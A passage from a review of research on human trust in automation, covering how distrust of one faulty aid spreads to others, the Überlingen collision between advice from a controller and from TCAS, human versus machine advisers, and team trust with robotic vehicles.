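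Researchers sometimes use "system-wide trust" to mean something weaker than full pooling. In *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022) count any spread of distrust between components as system-wide trust. Their definition would include an operator who trusts a good aid slightly less because of a bad one, even if the operator still trusts the good aid much more than the bad one.

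### Monitoring experiments

Keller and Rice (2009), in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, tested the two hypotheses with 36 participants. In a simulated drone flight, each participant monitored two gauges while following a moving target on a screen. Each gauge had its own aid, and the two aids differed in reliability. Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016), in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?*, report that the aids in the two-gauge work were 100%, 85% or 75% reliable and that participants could ignore their advice. Keller and Rice concluded that people combined their experience of both aids into one perceived reliability for the whole system, rather than judging each aid independently.

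With only two aids, the faulty one makes up half the system, so it might be reasonable to judge the whole system by it. Rice and Geels therefore used four gauges, with three perfect aids and one faulty one. They also dropped the tracking task and had the faulty aid miss problems instead of giving false alarms. Participants still judged the aids as a group. Winter, Rice and Reid report in *Using System-wide Trust Theory to Analyze Passenger Loss of Trust* that participants did so even after receiving accurate, detailed information about each aid's reliability.

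In *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, Geels, Rice and colleagues (2011) also used four gauges, with aids that were either 70% or 100% reliable. Information and feedback about the aids improved participants' performance, but their agreement rates still suggested a largely system-wide strategy.

An agreement rate is the share of trials in which the participant's answer matches the aid's recommendation. It measures reliance, not trust. When the aid is perfect, every disagreement is a mistake by the participant. But someone who reads a gauge well will agree with a perfect aid without trusting it, so a low rate means little unless researchers can compare it with that of a group whose aids all work.

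People may have doubted an aid they were told was perfect because they didn't believe the information. Checking a gauge also takes little effort when there is nothing else to do, so a participant in a single-task experiment could reasonably check everything. Keller and Rice's smaller experiment remains useful because it added a tracking task, so each check took attention away from tracking.

In *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice (2013) compared the effects of false alarms and misses in the eight-gauge experiments. One gauge had an aid that was 70% reliable and produced either false alarms or misses, while the other seven had perfect aids. Both kinds of error changed how participants treated the perfect aids, but false alarms did more damage to both compliance with alarms and reliance on silence.

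That second effect is surprising, because a false alarm is evidence about how reliable an aid's alarms are but gives little evidence about whether the aid misses problems. One possible explanation is that operators notice false alarms more easily than misses. Each false alarm leads the operator to check a gauge that turns out to be fine, whereas an operator who does not check may never discover a miss. False alarms might then lower people's general opinion of the automation as well as their response to alarms.

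*Using System-Wide Trust Theory to Reveal the Contagion Effects* (Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark, 2013) is a journal article that reports results with eight gauges. According to Rice and colleagues, one aid was 70% reliable in some conditions and 100% reliable in others, which provides a baseline for agreement rates. This study also found contagion, and false alarms produced more of it.

Simple averaging does not easily explain why one faulty aid among eight would lower trust in the others. It would lower each perfect aid only from 100% to about 96%, though a large enough experiment could detect a change that small. People may instead have given the faulty aid more than an eighth of the weight. That would fit the picture-recognition experiment, in which wrong advice changed trust about three times as much as correct advice.

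In a master's thesis, *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment*, Jackson (2026) had participants monitor two drones travelling to their goals while managing an automated collision-avoidance aid. Jackson compared drone reliabilities of 60% and 90%, and false alarms with misses. Participants trusted and used a perfectly reliable drone less when the other drone had low reliability. Jackson recorded both trust and use, so neither had to be inferred from the other.

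Across these studies, the evidence that good aids lose trust is much stronger than the evidence that faulty aids gain it. Keller and Rice's conclusion implies both, since people with a single level of trust for all the aids must overrate the worse one. But Rice and colleagues mention only the harm to the good aids when they summarise the experiments with two, four and eight gauges. Lopez and colleagues describe the common result as a "pull down", in which the faulty aid loses trust and the reliable ones lose a smaller amount. People with a single level of trust would not show that difference. The last row of the table above is therefore the closest match, because doubt spreads to the good aid but the operator still recognises the bad one.

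A researcher could test whether people trust a faulty aid more when the other aids are reliable by comparing how they treat the same 70% reliable aid alongside perfect aids and alongside other 70% reliable aids. If they check it less alongside perfect aids, those aids have increased trust in it.

Lopez and colleagues link system-wide trust, in which one faulty aid lowers trust in the rest, to slower responses, more checking and worse performance with reliable subsystems. They also cite a flight-simulation study by Bean, Rice and Keller, in which people who adopted system-wide trust did worse with every subsystem, whatever its reliability.

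### Passengers who imagine a failure

The gauges in these experiments were nearly identical, so it is easy to mistakenly treat them as a single system. In *System Wide Trust*, Mehta and Rice asked whether distrust would spread much further, including from machines to people. They surveyed 392 people in the United States and India, who read about a commercial flight on which the automated oxygen-mask system had failed. Respondents rated their trust in that system and in four other devices on the aircraft, then in the pilot, the co-pilot, the flight attendants, the maintenance manager and the airline's chief executive.

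In both countries, the failure lowered trust in the other devices and in the people. Americans gave more extreme ratings than Indians, whether or not the failure occurred. A mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable, suggested that emotion accounted for part of the drop in trust.

Winter and colleagues asked 98 Europeans to rate only the devices. One group read about a flight on which an alarm sounds, the oxygen masks fall, and the pilot announces that it was a mistake and there is no emergency. This group trusted the autopilot, flaps, landing gear and seat video screen less than a group that read about an uneventful flight. In most cases, trust in these devices dropped nearly as much as trust in the masks.

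Rice and colleagues repeated the survey with 94 Americans, then asked another 120 to imagine a rental car whose low-fuel light came on when the tank was almost full. The false warning reduced trust in the car's cruise control, backup camera, power steering and antilock brakes.

These surveys are weaker evidence of contagion than the monitoring experiments, even though some had more participants. The respondents did not have to rely on anything, so their ratings show only what people say about a situation they have just read about. A passenger also has no way to check the flaps or switch off the landing gear. Rice and colleagues acknowledge that words and actions may differ, but expect no major difference because researchers first found system-wide trust by studying behaviour. That reasoning applies to operators and their gauges, but not to trust in flight attendants or a chief executive,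 which the monitoring experiments did not examine.

The drop in trust may be reasonable, because the same company maintains all the components, although Winter and colleagues call it somewhat illogical to assume that the failed one is related to the others. Suppose one aircraft in ten is badly maintained, and oxygen masks drop by mistake on one in 1,000 flights by those aircraft and one in 10,000 flights by the rest. After a false deployment, the chance that the aircraft is badly maintained rises from 10% to about 53%. A passenger who knows nothing else about the flaps should then trust them less, and should probably think less of the maintenance manager too. This reasoning does less to justify a loss of trust in the flight attendants.

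In the monitoring experiments, by contrast, participants could watch each aid at work, and one aid's errors were unrelated to the others' performance, so continuing to doubt a perfect aid was much more clearly a mistake.

In their surveys, Rice and colleagues tested a dozen or more personal characteristics, including age, income, education and familiarity with automation. The only one that predicted the loss of trust in devices that had not failed was how negatively people feel when automation fails. It accounted for 21% of the variation in that loss among those who read about the failed masks and 18% among those who read about the false fuel warning.

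Finding the same predictor twice makes a fluke less likely, which matters because the method searches many variables and the two groups had only 49 and 61 people. But respondents reported these feelings after reading about a failure and rating their trust, so the scenario or their own ratings may have influenced their answers. The result therefore does not show that negative feelings cause contagion.

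### Attempts to keep trust separate

Lopez and colleagues review two attempts to help operators tell aids apart and trust each one separately, one using better feedback and the other more distinctive designs. Both had limited success. Walliser, de Visser and Shaw gave people feedback on the performance of every component. This stopped participants from trusting all components equally, but one unreliable component still lowered trust in the reliable ones. Kluck and colleagues had people identify targets with the help of four drones, which looked alike for half the participants and differed in colour, wing shape and size for the rest. Trust ratings and compliance suggested system-wide trust in both groups. Participants may have noticed the differences but still thought of each aircraft as just another drone.

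Lopez and colleagues tried giving each component its own name and voice. Their 82 undergraduate participants used a simulated phone app to set the lights in four rooms of a house. For each room, they could move a slider themselves or leave it to a voice assistant. Half the participants had one assistant for the whole house, and half had a different one for each room. The automation worked perfectly for the first 12 trials. In the next 48, it was right 60% of the time in the living room and remained perfect elsewhere.

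Participants rated their trust in the automation for each room from 0 to 100 after each stage. Use is the share of trials in which they left a room to the automation. The figures for the other rooms are averages across those three rooms.

| | One voice, before | One voice, after | Four voices, before | Four voices, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, living room | 47 | 21 | 45 | 24 |
| Trust, other rooms | 46 | 65 | 45 | 42 |
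| Use, living room | 35% | 28% | 35% | 22% |
| Use, other rooms | 34% | 51% | 36% | 35% |

With four voices, trust in the living room fell and trust in the other rooms did not detectably change, as the component-specific hypothesis predicts. With one voice, trust in the other rooms rose. Lopez and colleagues interpret this rise as system-wide trust, because opinions of the other rooms changed while those rooms' reliability stayed the same. They conclude that separate voices promoted component-specific trust.

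The result supports that conclusion only weakly. If trust were system-wide, the faulty room should have lowered trust in the good ones, but trust in them rose. Since trust did not fall even with a single voice, the experiment cannot show that four voices prevent a fall. Trust may have risen because the perfect rooms looked better beside a faulty one, and Lopez and colleagues cite an earlier study with a similar effect. Honesty could also explain the rise, since an assistant that admits its failures in the living room may be easier to believe when it reports success in the bedroom.

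Lopez and colleagues also consider whether the one-voice group was becoming better calibrated. After 12 perfect trials, both groups rated the automation at only about 45, so their trust in the rooms that kept working could still rise considerably. If so, the four-voice design was harmful, because it left trust in three perfect aids at 42. Lopez and colleagues prefer their own explanation, but distinguishing between the two would require a group whose automation never failed.

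Average use followed much the same pattern as average trust, but the effect of the number of voices on use was not statistically significant. Across both groups, people used the living-room automation less and the other rooms' automation more after the failures began. They therefore treated good and bad components differently, whichever design they had. They also had little reason to depend on the aids. They rated their confidence in doing the task unaided above 90 out of 100, and mistakes had no consequences.

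A larger difference between aids may limit the spread of distrust better than a new voice does. In Atchley's (2023) master's thesis, *The effectiveness of system-wide trust repair strategies*, participants supervised three automated tasks that differed in appearance and function. When the automation for a task involving animals became less reliable in the second of three blocks, trust fell for that task only. The usual result with gauges is the opposite. However, Atchley reports that coding problems in a task involving dials, one of the two tasks to which distrust could have spread, compromised the findings.

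Atchley also tested trust repair, an attempt to restore trust after a failure, for example with an apology or an explanation. If operators have one level of trust for a whole system, a successful repair for one aid should raise trust in all of them. But the repair did not restore trust even in the animal task, and trust in the other tasks had not fallen, so the thesis leaves open whether repair carries over between aids. Lopez and colleagues avoided the issue by having their assistants report failures in neutral words, without apologising.

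Designers may sometimes want one faulty aid to lower operators' trust in the rest. Lopez and colleagues give the example of a processing plant that is safe only if every subsystem works, so an operator should stop using all of them when one becomes unreliable. Aids that share a sensor can also fail together, so a fault in one is evidence that the other may be faulty. Rice and colleagues therefore recommend teaching operators which systems depend on each other and which work independently. Without this knowledge, a pilot might refuse help from a working system in an emergency because an unrelated one had failed.

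### When operators seem to pool

Some of the earliest experiments found that a faulty aid did little to lower trust in others. In the 1990s, Lee and Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant with three subsystems, each of which they could control by hand or leave to automation. One subsystem sometimes failed, and trust in it changed independently of trust in the other two. Muir and Moray used a similar plant and found that distrust of one function of a component spread to another function of the same component, but not to an independent component.

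Muir and Moray's finding is less secure than it once looked. FORRT, an organisation that promotes reproducible research, lists one attempt to repeat their study in its atlas of replications, under the entry *Trust in automation. Part II*. The entry classes that attempt, by Lee and colleagues in 2021, as failed. The data patterns did not match the original ones. The entry gives a single verdict on the whole study, so it is unclear whether the specific finding about the spread of distrust failed to replicate.

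Lee and Moray's participants worked with the plant over several days, whereas most later studies lasted about an hour or less. This could matter because the record of similar aids is useful evidence about an aid the operator has seen little of. Suppose again that an operator has the perfect aid X and the 70% aid Y, and gives their joint average of 85% as much weight as ten observations. After ten recommendations from each aid, the operator would put X at (10 + 8.5) / 20 = 92.5% and Y at (7 + 8.5) / 20 = 77.5%. After 100 recommendations from each, the estimates would be 98.6% and 71.4%. Some pooling is therefore sensible at first and should fade with experience. This reasoning cannot explain why people kept pooling after learning each aid's true reliability, unless they doubted what the experimenters had told them.

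Lopez and colleagues suggest another cause, which they call low decisional freedom. Many of the studies that found system-wide trust imposed time limits, a difficult main task or a second task. People under such pressure may see no practical alternative to relying on the automation as a whole, and so have little reason to judge each aid separately. Participants in the lighting task worked at their own pace and could easily do without the assistants. But high workload cannot be necessary for system-wide trust, because Rice and Geels found it with no second task.

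Similarity between the aids is the most consistently supported cause of pooling. Pooling appeared with rows of gauges and with sets of drones, even when the drones looked different. It was absent or limited in the plant simulations and in Atchley's thesis, where the aids did different jobs. The passenger surveys are an exception, since oxygen masks and landing gear have little in common, but those respondents had no direct experience of either. The plant simulations also differed from the gauge experiments in length and in how much choice they gave operators, so these differences may account for effects attributed to similarity. Pooling therefore seems most likely when an operator has several aids that do the same job and has not worked with them for long, and time pressure may strengthen the effect.

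## A person and a machine that give opposite advice: the Überlingen collision and laboratory tests

Operators sometimes get conflicting advice from a person and a machine and have to choose between them, sometimes within seconds. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154M flying from Moscow to Barcelona collided with a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on the two aircraft. The Tupolev's crew had followed an air traffic controller, while the Boeing's crew had followed their collision-avoidance computer. Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, reconstructed the event in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), using flight recorders, radio and radar recordings, and the memory of the Tupolev's collision-avoidance computer.

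### How the collision-avoidance system works

Both aircraft carried the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which works independently of controllers and ground equipment. It queries the transponders of nearby aircraft and uses the replies to track their distance, direction and height. Every second, it recalculates the time until the closest approach. At cruising height, it warns the pilots of traffic when about 48 seconds remain. If the aircraft still seem likely to pass too close when about 35 seconds remain, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend.

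The systems on the two aircraft coordinate their advisories, so if one crew hears "climb", the other hears "descend". At Überlingen, both aircraft were flying at about 36,000 feet. Because the Boeing was some 50 feet lower, its system issued the "descend" advisory, so that neither aircraft would have to cross the other's path.

The pilots have to fly the manoeuvre themselves. The system is designed for pilots who react within five seconds and then climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute. An advisory to descend is safe partly because the other crew has an advisory to climb, so a pilot who does the opposite of what their advisory says reduces the protection for both aircraft.

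### The last fifty seconds

Five people sat in the Tupolev's cockpit. The pilot in the left seat was flying, supervised by an instructor in the right seat, who was in command. A copilot with no assigned duties sat behind them. The crew had noticed the Boeing on their TCAS display more than two minutes before the collision and had been discussing its position.

| Seconds before collision | Event |
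|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic. |
| 43 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev's crew to descend to 35,000 feet. The instructor orders the descent before the message ends. |
| 36 | TCAS issues "climb" in the Tupolev and "descend" in the Boeing. The Tupolev's pilot is already pushing the nose down. |
| 34 | The Boeing's crew switches off the autopilot and starts to descend. |
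| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot points out the instruction to climb. The instructor answers that the controller is guiding them down. |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction to descend. |
| 22 | TCAS calls for a faster descent in the Boeing, and its crew complies. |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports a "TCAS descent" by radio. The controller does not hear it. |
| 8 | TCAS calls for a faster climb in the Tupolev. The copilot again points this out. |
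| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet. |

The controller did not know that either crew had received an advisory, because TCAS did not send advisories to the ground. His radar picture updated every 12 seconds, and it showed the Boeing's descent only about 8 seconds before the collision. By then, he thought he had solved the problem, and he was handling a delayed Airbus on another frequency at the next workstation.

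The Tupolev's crew had heard nothing to suggest that the Boeing was descending until the Boeing's crew reported it by radio 13 seconds before the collision, and nobody in the Tupolev's cockpit reacted. The controller had also told them that the Boeing was ahead to the right when it was ahead to the left, and the instructor searched the wrong part of the sky.

The Boeing's captain could have heard the controller tell the Tupolev to descend, because both crews were on the same frequency. But his own advisory came during the last second of that message, and the BFU thinks he probably did not work out what the message meant for him. His copilot had been on the way to the lavatory and was not yet wearing a headset.

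The crews could not resolve the conflict by looking out of the window. Both aircraft had lights and visibility was good, but nobody can reliably judge another aircraft's height at night without reference points. Both crews therefore had to act on advice they could not check.

TCAS can reverse its advisories if the aircraft move in the wrong directions, but this version required them to be already more than 100 feet apart vertically in the new direction. The Boeing and the Tupolev descended at nearly the same rate and stayed too close in height to meet that condition. The rule was deliberately restrictive because frequent changes of instruction would have undermined pilots' trust in the system.

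### The ties between crews, machines and controller

The network has five members (two crews, two TCAS units and one controller) and 20 possible ties. This table covers the ties that mattered most. Its entries describe reliance because nobody measured trust.

| Who relies | On the controller | On the aircraft's own TCAS | On a crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tupolev crew | Followed his instruction to descend | Acted against "climb" | Needed the Boeing not to descend |
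| Boeing crew | Had no instruction from him to change height | Followed "descend" | Needed the Tupolev not to descend |
| Controller | – | Knew of no advisory | Relied on the Tupolev to descend |

The Boeing's crew trusted their TCAS unit, but the manoeuvre also depended on the other crew trusting theirs. The pilots had not agreed with each other to follow the directions that the two units had exchanged.

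If the Boeing had stayed level and the Tupolev had descended exactly as it did, they would have passed about 1,100 feet apart. The next table compares this with the other combinations. Except for the actual collision, it assumes that any crew following TCAS would have reacted after five seconds and then climbed or descended at 1,500 feet per minute.

| | Boeing stays level | Boeing follows TCAS and descends |
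|---|---|---|
| Tupolev follows the controller and descends | about 1,100 feet apart | collision |
| Tupolev follows TCAS and climbs | about 775 feet apart | about 1,550 feet apart |

On these estimates, the aircraft would have avoided each other if the Boeing had stayed level while the Tupolev followed the controller's instruction, or if both crews had followed their TCAS advisories. They collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. This was a coordination problem, which the crews could not have solved just by correctly judging how reliable the controller and TCAS usually were.

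Treating each crew as a single point in the network also hides the disagreement inside the Tupolev. The copilot twice pointed out the instruction to climb, but he ranked below the instructor and had no official role on that flight.

### How the investigators explained the collision

This network analysis is an interpretation. The BFU explained the collision in terms of procedures, training and staffing. It found that the immediate causes were that the controller noticed the conflict too late and that the Tupolev's crew followed his instruction instead of the TCAS advisory. It also cited the poor integration of TCAS into aviation rules and the way the Swiss air traffic company staffed its night shifts.

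The rules were inconsistent. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets international standards for air travel, warned against manoeuvring opposite to an advisory. But that warning appeared in a mainly technical document, while ICAO's procedures for pilots allowed them to use their "best judgement". The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a backup to air traffic control, which could suggest that controllers had priority. The Tupolev's manual prohibited manoeuvres opposite to an advisory but also described the controller's instructions as one of the most important means of avoiding a collision. The crew therefore broke one rule by doing what another seemed to require.

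Neither crew's training had covered a TCAS advisory that contradicted a controller. The Boeing's pilots had practised responding to advisories in a simulator, but the Tupolev's pilots had trained only in the classroom and in a parked aircraft. According to the Tupolev's operator, its pilots had never encountered a TCAS event in flight. They had much more direct experience with controllers, whom they had worked with throughout their careers, than with TCAS.

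Two controllers were on duty in Zurich that night, but one had gone to rest, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. The other covered two workstations while technical work left him without a visual conflict alert or his main telephone line. The backup line was faulty, and he tried seven times to call another airport about the Airbus. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried eleven times to phone him, without success. He would have had to order the descent at least a minute earlier to keep the aircraft properly separated. Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic company, accepted the criticism of its controller training and safety management, according to *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, a FlightGlobal article.

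In the BFU's account, trust is one possible influence on the instructor. He may have had high expectations of controllers or reservations about TCAS, or he may not have known that TCAS normally gives the other aircraft the opposite instruction. The investigators could not tell which of these reasons applied, or whether several did. They assumed that the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first. If so, the seven-second difference in timing mattered a great deal, whatever the instructor thought of each adviser in general.

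ICAO later changed its procedures. Pilots must now follow a resolution advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

### Choosing a route for a convoy

Pearson, Welk and colleagues (2016) cite the collision at the start of *Differences in Trust between Human and Automated Decision Aids*, which reports an experiment on how people choose between a human and an automated adviser. They asked 126 undergraduates to choose the safest of three routes for a military convoy through a hostile city. A map showed enemy territory and the sites of earlier bomb attacks, and one route clearly had the fewest dangers. In a 30-second video, an intelligence officer recommended a different route based on separate information. Neither source supported the third route.

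After choosing, participants rated their trust in the officer and the map, their workload, and how risky the situation seemed. Beforehand, they had answered questions about how much they trust people in general.

People who reported a higher workload trusted the map less, by 0.23 standard deviations for each standard deviation of workload. People who perceived more risk trusted the officer more, by 0.20 standard deviations for each standard deviation of perceived risk, but perceived risk made no difference to trust in the map. General trust was a stronger predictor than either workload or perceived risk. People who scored high on it trusted both advisers more, which shows that trusting a person more need not mean trusting a machine less.

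Reliance did not follow the same pattern. Slightly more participants chose the officer's route than the map's, but the difference was not statistically significant. Reliance also did not vary significantly with workload or risk. The experiment is therefore better evidence of participants' opinions of the two advisers than of which advice people follow.

Even for trust, the results do not show cause and effect, because Pearson and colleagues did not vary the workload or the risk; participants rated both after making their choice. Someone who found the map confusing might therefore have reported both a high workload and low trust. The workload questions also correlated poorly with one another, perhaps because some asked about physical effort in a task that required only a mouse and keyboard. The map was also hardly an automated adviser, since participants had to work out its recommendation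 themselves.

In an earlier experiment by Lyons and Stokes, which used the same task, the 40 participants relied more on the automated tool when the researchers increased the risk. This seems to contradict the results above, and Pearson and colleagues question whether the human adviser in that experiment was consistent from trial to trial. But both results can be true, because the earlier experiment measured reliance under risk set by the experimenter, while the later finding concerns trust among people who felt more at risk. Someone might trust an officer more in a dangerous situation and still choose the route with fewer bomb sites.

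Workload may affect trust and reliance differently too. Pearson and colleagues cite research by Biros, Daly and Gunsch in which a higher workload led to more reliance on automation. Busy operators may have to use an aid because they have no time to decide whether it deserves trust. Pearson and colleagues suggest that the opposite mechanism explains their own result, with assessing the tool becoming too much extra work. Testing these explanations would require an experiment that sets the workload in advance and records both trust and choices over many trials.

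Participants in the convoy task also chose a route for only one convoy, and its safety did not depend on whether another convoy followed the map or the officer. The Tupolev crew's choice was so dangerous because its outcome depended on which advice the other crew followed.

### Two advisers and a yes-or-no question

When two advisers disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them must give the same answer as the operator. For example, if an operator thinks a sonar image shows a mine, a colleague agrees, and an automated aid detects nothing, the operator is in a majority of two to one. The operator would still be in the majority if the colleague and the aid swapped answers.

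Merritt and colleagues proposed in 2015 that opposite advice from a person and a machine encourages operators to keep their own answers and disregard the advice. In their experiment with a human and an automated adviser, trust in the automated aid was related to reliance on it only in the first half of the task. In their earlier experiment with an automated aid alone, the relationship lasted throughout the task.

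However, the operator's answer may not be the best one even when it is guaranteed a majority. Suppose the operator is right 65% of the time and the colleague 70%, their errors are independent, and mines are present in half the images. The next table compares two strategies. In the first, the operator changes their answer only when both advisers oppose it. In the second, the operator always follows the aid.

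| Aid's accuracy | Keep own answer when advisers disagree | Always follow the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 76% correct | 70% correct |
| 90% | 85% correct | 90% correct |

The aid is worth following against both the operator and the colleague only if it is right more than about 81% of the time. If the operator and the colleague tend to make the same mistakes, their agreement counts for less, and a somewhat less accurate aid could be worth following.

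Keeping an answer when the advisers disagree with each other is also different from ignoring advice. In the first row, an operator who ignored all advice would be right 65% of the time, compared with 76% for one who sides with the majority. The whole improvement comes from cases where both advisers oppose the operator. An experiment should therefore report these cases separately from those where the advisers disagree with each other. Otherwise, an operator who uses advice sensibly could look like one who rejects it.

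The argument does not extend to questions with more than two possible answers. In the convoy task, a participant could prefer the third route and agree with neither adviser. The argument also assumes that the operator has formed an opinion before hearing any advice. The Tupolev's instructor had ordered a descent because the controller asked for one, so his decision and the controller's instruction were a single piece of evidence. When the controller repeated the instruction, he added little evidence because he still did not know about the advisories. But the BFU concluded that the repetition confirmed the pilots' belief that they had decided correctly, which resembles correlation neglect.

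A later mine-detection experiment shows how one adviser's errors can affect opinions of the other. Fifty students judged 340 sonar images, first alone and then with advice from an automated aid and a supposed human teammate. The computer generated both sets of advice, which were right about 70% of the time. Most of the aid's errors were false alarms for half the students and missed mines for the rest.

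The type of error had no detectable effect on trust in the aid. However, students whose aid mostly missed mines trusted their teammate more, although the difference was only just statistically significant. They were also the only students whose self-confidence rose during the task. They may have noticed objects that the aid had missed, which would have made their own judgement and their teammate's look better by comparison. But they got no feedback after each answer, so they could not be sure who was right.

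If a guaranteed majority were enough to make people trust themselves more, self-confidence should rise in both groups. Still, this is only indirect evidence about self-reliance, because the published results cover the students' ratings but not their decisions, which are left for a later paper.

### When a person and a machine make the same mistake

People may also judge the same error differently depending on whether a person or a machine made it. One prominent theory holds that many people expect machines to be almost perfect, so a machine's mistake damages trust more than a person's. Researchers call this expectation the perfect automation schema. They have proposed no equivalent for human advisers, because people expect humans to make mistakes.

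Trust in a machine can fall further than trust in a colleague simply because people expected more of the machine. Suppose someone expects a machine to be right 99% of the time and a colleague 80%, and gives each expectation as much weight as 20 observations. Both then make three mistakes in ten tries. The estimate for the machine falls about 10 percentage points, to (19.8 + 7) / 30 = 89%, and the estimate for the colleague falls about 3 points, to (16 + 7) / 30 = 77%. The person has applied the same rule to both and still trusts the machine more.

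The mine-detection experiment partly fits the theory. Trust in the automated aid fell during the task, while trust in the human teammate stayed about the same, although the aid and the teammate were similarly accurate.

Ross (2008) found the opposite for reliance in *Moderators Of Trust And Reliance Across Multiple Decision Aids*, a dissertation using a simulated search of an office building. After an adviser made an obvious error, participants were less likely to agree with its next recommendations if they believed it was human than if they believed it was a robot. They may have attributed the error to carelessness in a person but to a technical limit that applies only in certain conditions in a robot, though this explanation is a guess.

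Ross also found that participants could tell reliable advisers from unreliable ones, but that the reliability of one adviser biased their trust in the other. The size and direction of this bias depended on whether the pair was two humans, two similar robots or two different robots. Distrust of one adviser may therefore spread to another differently when the advisers are human than when they are automated.

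In *Trust Violations in Human-Human and Human-Robot Interactions*, Alarcon, Hamdan and colleagues (2022) measured trust partly by how much money people risked. Each of the 44 participants had $50 and could lend up to $13 per round to a partner, either a human or a small humanoid robot. The partner, whose actions were recorded in advance, ran through a virtual maze collecting boxes for money and then decided how much to return.

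In the third and fourth of five rounds, the partner broke the participant's trust in one of three ways. Some partners performed badly and ran into buildings, some chose boxes whose earnings they could not share, and some returned less money than they had promised. The participant got back the same amount in each case, so any difference in trust had to come from the apparent reason for the loss.

Poor performance lowered participants' ratings of their partner's ability more than the other two violations did, but the effect was similar for humans and robots. Alarcon and colleagues had predicted that it would damage trust in the robot more. Participants also lent more to the robot over time than to the human. These results do not support the idea that people are especially unforgiving of machines. But each combination of partner and violation had only about seven participants, so the experiment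 could easily have missed a moderate difference.

Other evidence does support that idea. Alarcon and colleagues describe an experiment by de Visser and colleagues in which people predicted the next number in a sequence with help from a computer, an avatar or a human. Trust fell as the advice became less reliable, but it fell less for the more human advisers. In later experiments in the series, the effect depended on the setting and on how the researchers measured trust.

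Together, these studies do not establish that people generally judge a machine more harshly than a human for the same error. They used different measures (trust ratings, agreement with the next recommendation and the size of a loan). The errors also differed in how obvious they were and in what they seemed to show about the adviser.

### What a priority rule can do that trust cannot

Better calibrated trust helps an operator choose the more reliable adviser, but in a case like Überlingen, each crew also needs to know which adviser the other will follow. Suppose a controller tells one crew to descend while TCAS tells it to climb and the other crew to descend. If the first crew follows TCAS with probability *p* and the second independently does so with probability *q*, the chance that both descend is (1 − *p*) × *q*.

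| First crew follows TCAS | Second crew follows TCAS | Chance that both descend |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 50% | 99% | about 50% |
| 90% | 90% | 9% |
| 99% | 99% | about 1% |

Increasing one crew's trust in the machine is not enough. In the second row, only the second crew becomes more likely to follow TCAS, and the danger doubles. A common rule avoids this by changing both crews' behaviour together, and it lets each crew predict what the other will do. The Boeing's crew followed the correct procedure and still died because the other crew did not.

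The BFU had good reasons for preferring TCAS, although a rule that always favoured the controller could also coordinate the crews if he gave compatible instructions in time. An advisory appears only when ordinary separation has failed or is about to fail. TCAS updates its predictions every second and coordinates the two aircraft directly, whereas the Zurich controller was working with an older radar picture. The investigators concluded that pilots who receive an advisory have no better basis for a decision. They also warned that checking with the controller could use up the time needed to avoid a collision.

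A clear rule can also help a junior crew member challenge a senior one. The Tupolev's copilot could only point out the TCAS advisory. If everyone in the cockpit had learned that an advisory overrides a controller, he could have cited a rule that bound the instructor too. The Tupolev's manual already prohibited manoeuvres opposite to an advisory, so a printed rule is not enough. Crews also need consistent wording and practice with conflicting instructions.

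Even in aviation, no single machine should always take priority, so a priority rule has to specify which warnings it covers and which hazards override it. The Tupolev's manual gave the ground proximity warning priority over TCAS because a manoeuvre that avoids another aircraft can still lead into a mountain. TCAS also stops issuing advisories close to the ground and cannot detect aircraft without working transponders.

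The same kind of rule can do more harm than good for decisions that do not need coordination. Suppose a camera system identifies vehicles correctly 90% of the time in clear weather and 55% in fog, while a human observer is right 75% of the time in both. If half the cases occur in fog, always following the machine gives 72.5% accuracy, slightly worse than always following the observer. Following the machine in clear weather and the observer in fog gives 82.5%. A fixed rule would prevent the operator from switching between them, and nobody else would benefit from the operator's predictability.

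The convoy task is closer to this second case. The map showed past attacks, while the officer had separate information, perhaps about an attack planned for that day. An operator ordered to always follow the map would have to ignore that information. The order could still work better than letting operators choose if the map were much more reliable than the officer, or if operators could not tell when the officer was right. To decide whether to give such an order, a commander would need records of how often each adviser had been right when they disagreed, and under what conditions.

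## Crews with robotic vehicles: whether trust in the team follows trust in the machine

In a crew with robotic vehicles, each person's trust in the team as a whole (team trust) is separate from their trust in each vehicle and each colleague. When a vehicle breaks down, its operator will probably trust it less, but may or may not trust the team less.

Many studies cannot show whether trust in the team follows trust in the machine. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review of experiments, points out that researchers typically measure team trust by whether people trust the artificial agents. A study of the link has to ask people about their trust in the machine and in the team separately.

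### Two missions with scripted breakdowns

A 2022 conference paper, *Team and Individual Trust Progression for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, reports an experiment on trust in teams that work with robotic vehicles. The researchers divided 66 people, most of them students, into 22 teams of three. In each team, two operators (Blue 1 and Blue 2) each controlled a robotic combat vehicle in a landscape built in the video game Minecraft, and the third member (Blue 6) coordinated the mission. The team scouted an area for targets and friendly forces. Each member was in a different place, and they talked over a video call.

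Two experimenters played the part of the vehicles' automation, a technique called the Wizard of Oz method. They shadowed the controls, alerted the operators when possible infantry came into view, and zoomed in on it. A third experimenter played the mission commander.

Each team completed two missions of three phases each. Each phase lasted 12 to 16 minutes and followed a three-minute planning session. The script included two major vehicle faults. In phase 3, one vehicle could not move, and the other had to drive to it for the repair. In phase 6, one vehicle's view was limited to three blocks ahead, and the other had to lead it to the extraction point.

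After each phase, the operators rated four statements on a seven-point scale: "I can rely on my team", "I can rely on my RCV" (robotic combat vehicle), and the same statement about the other operator and the coordinator. These are the mean ratings for the vehicle and the team.

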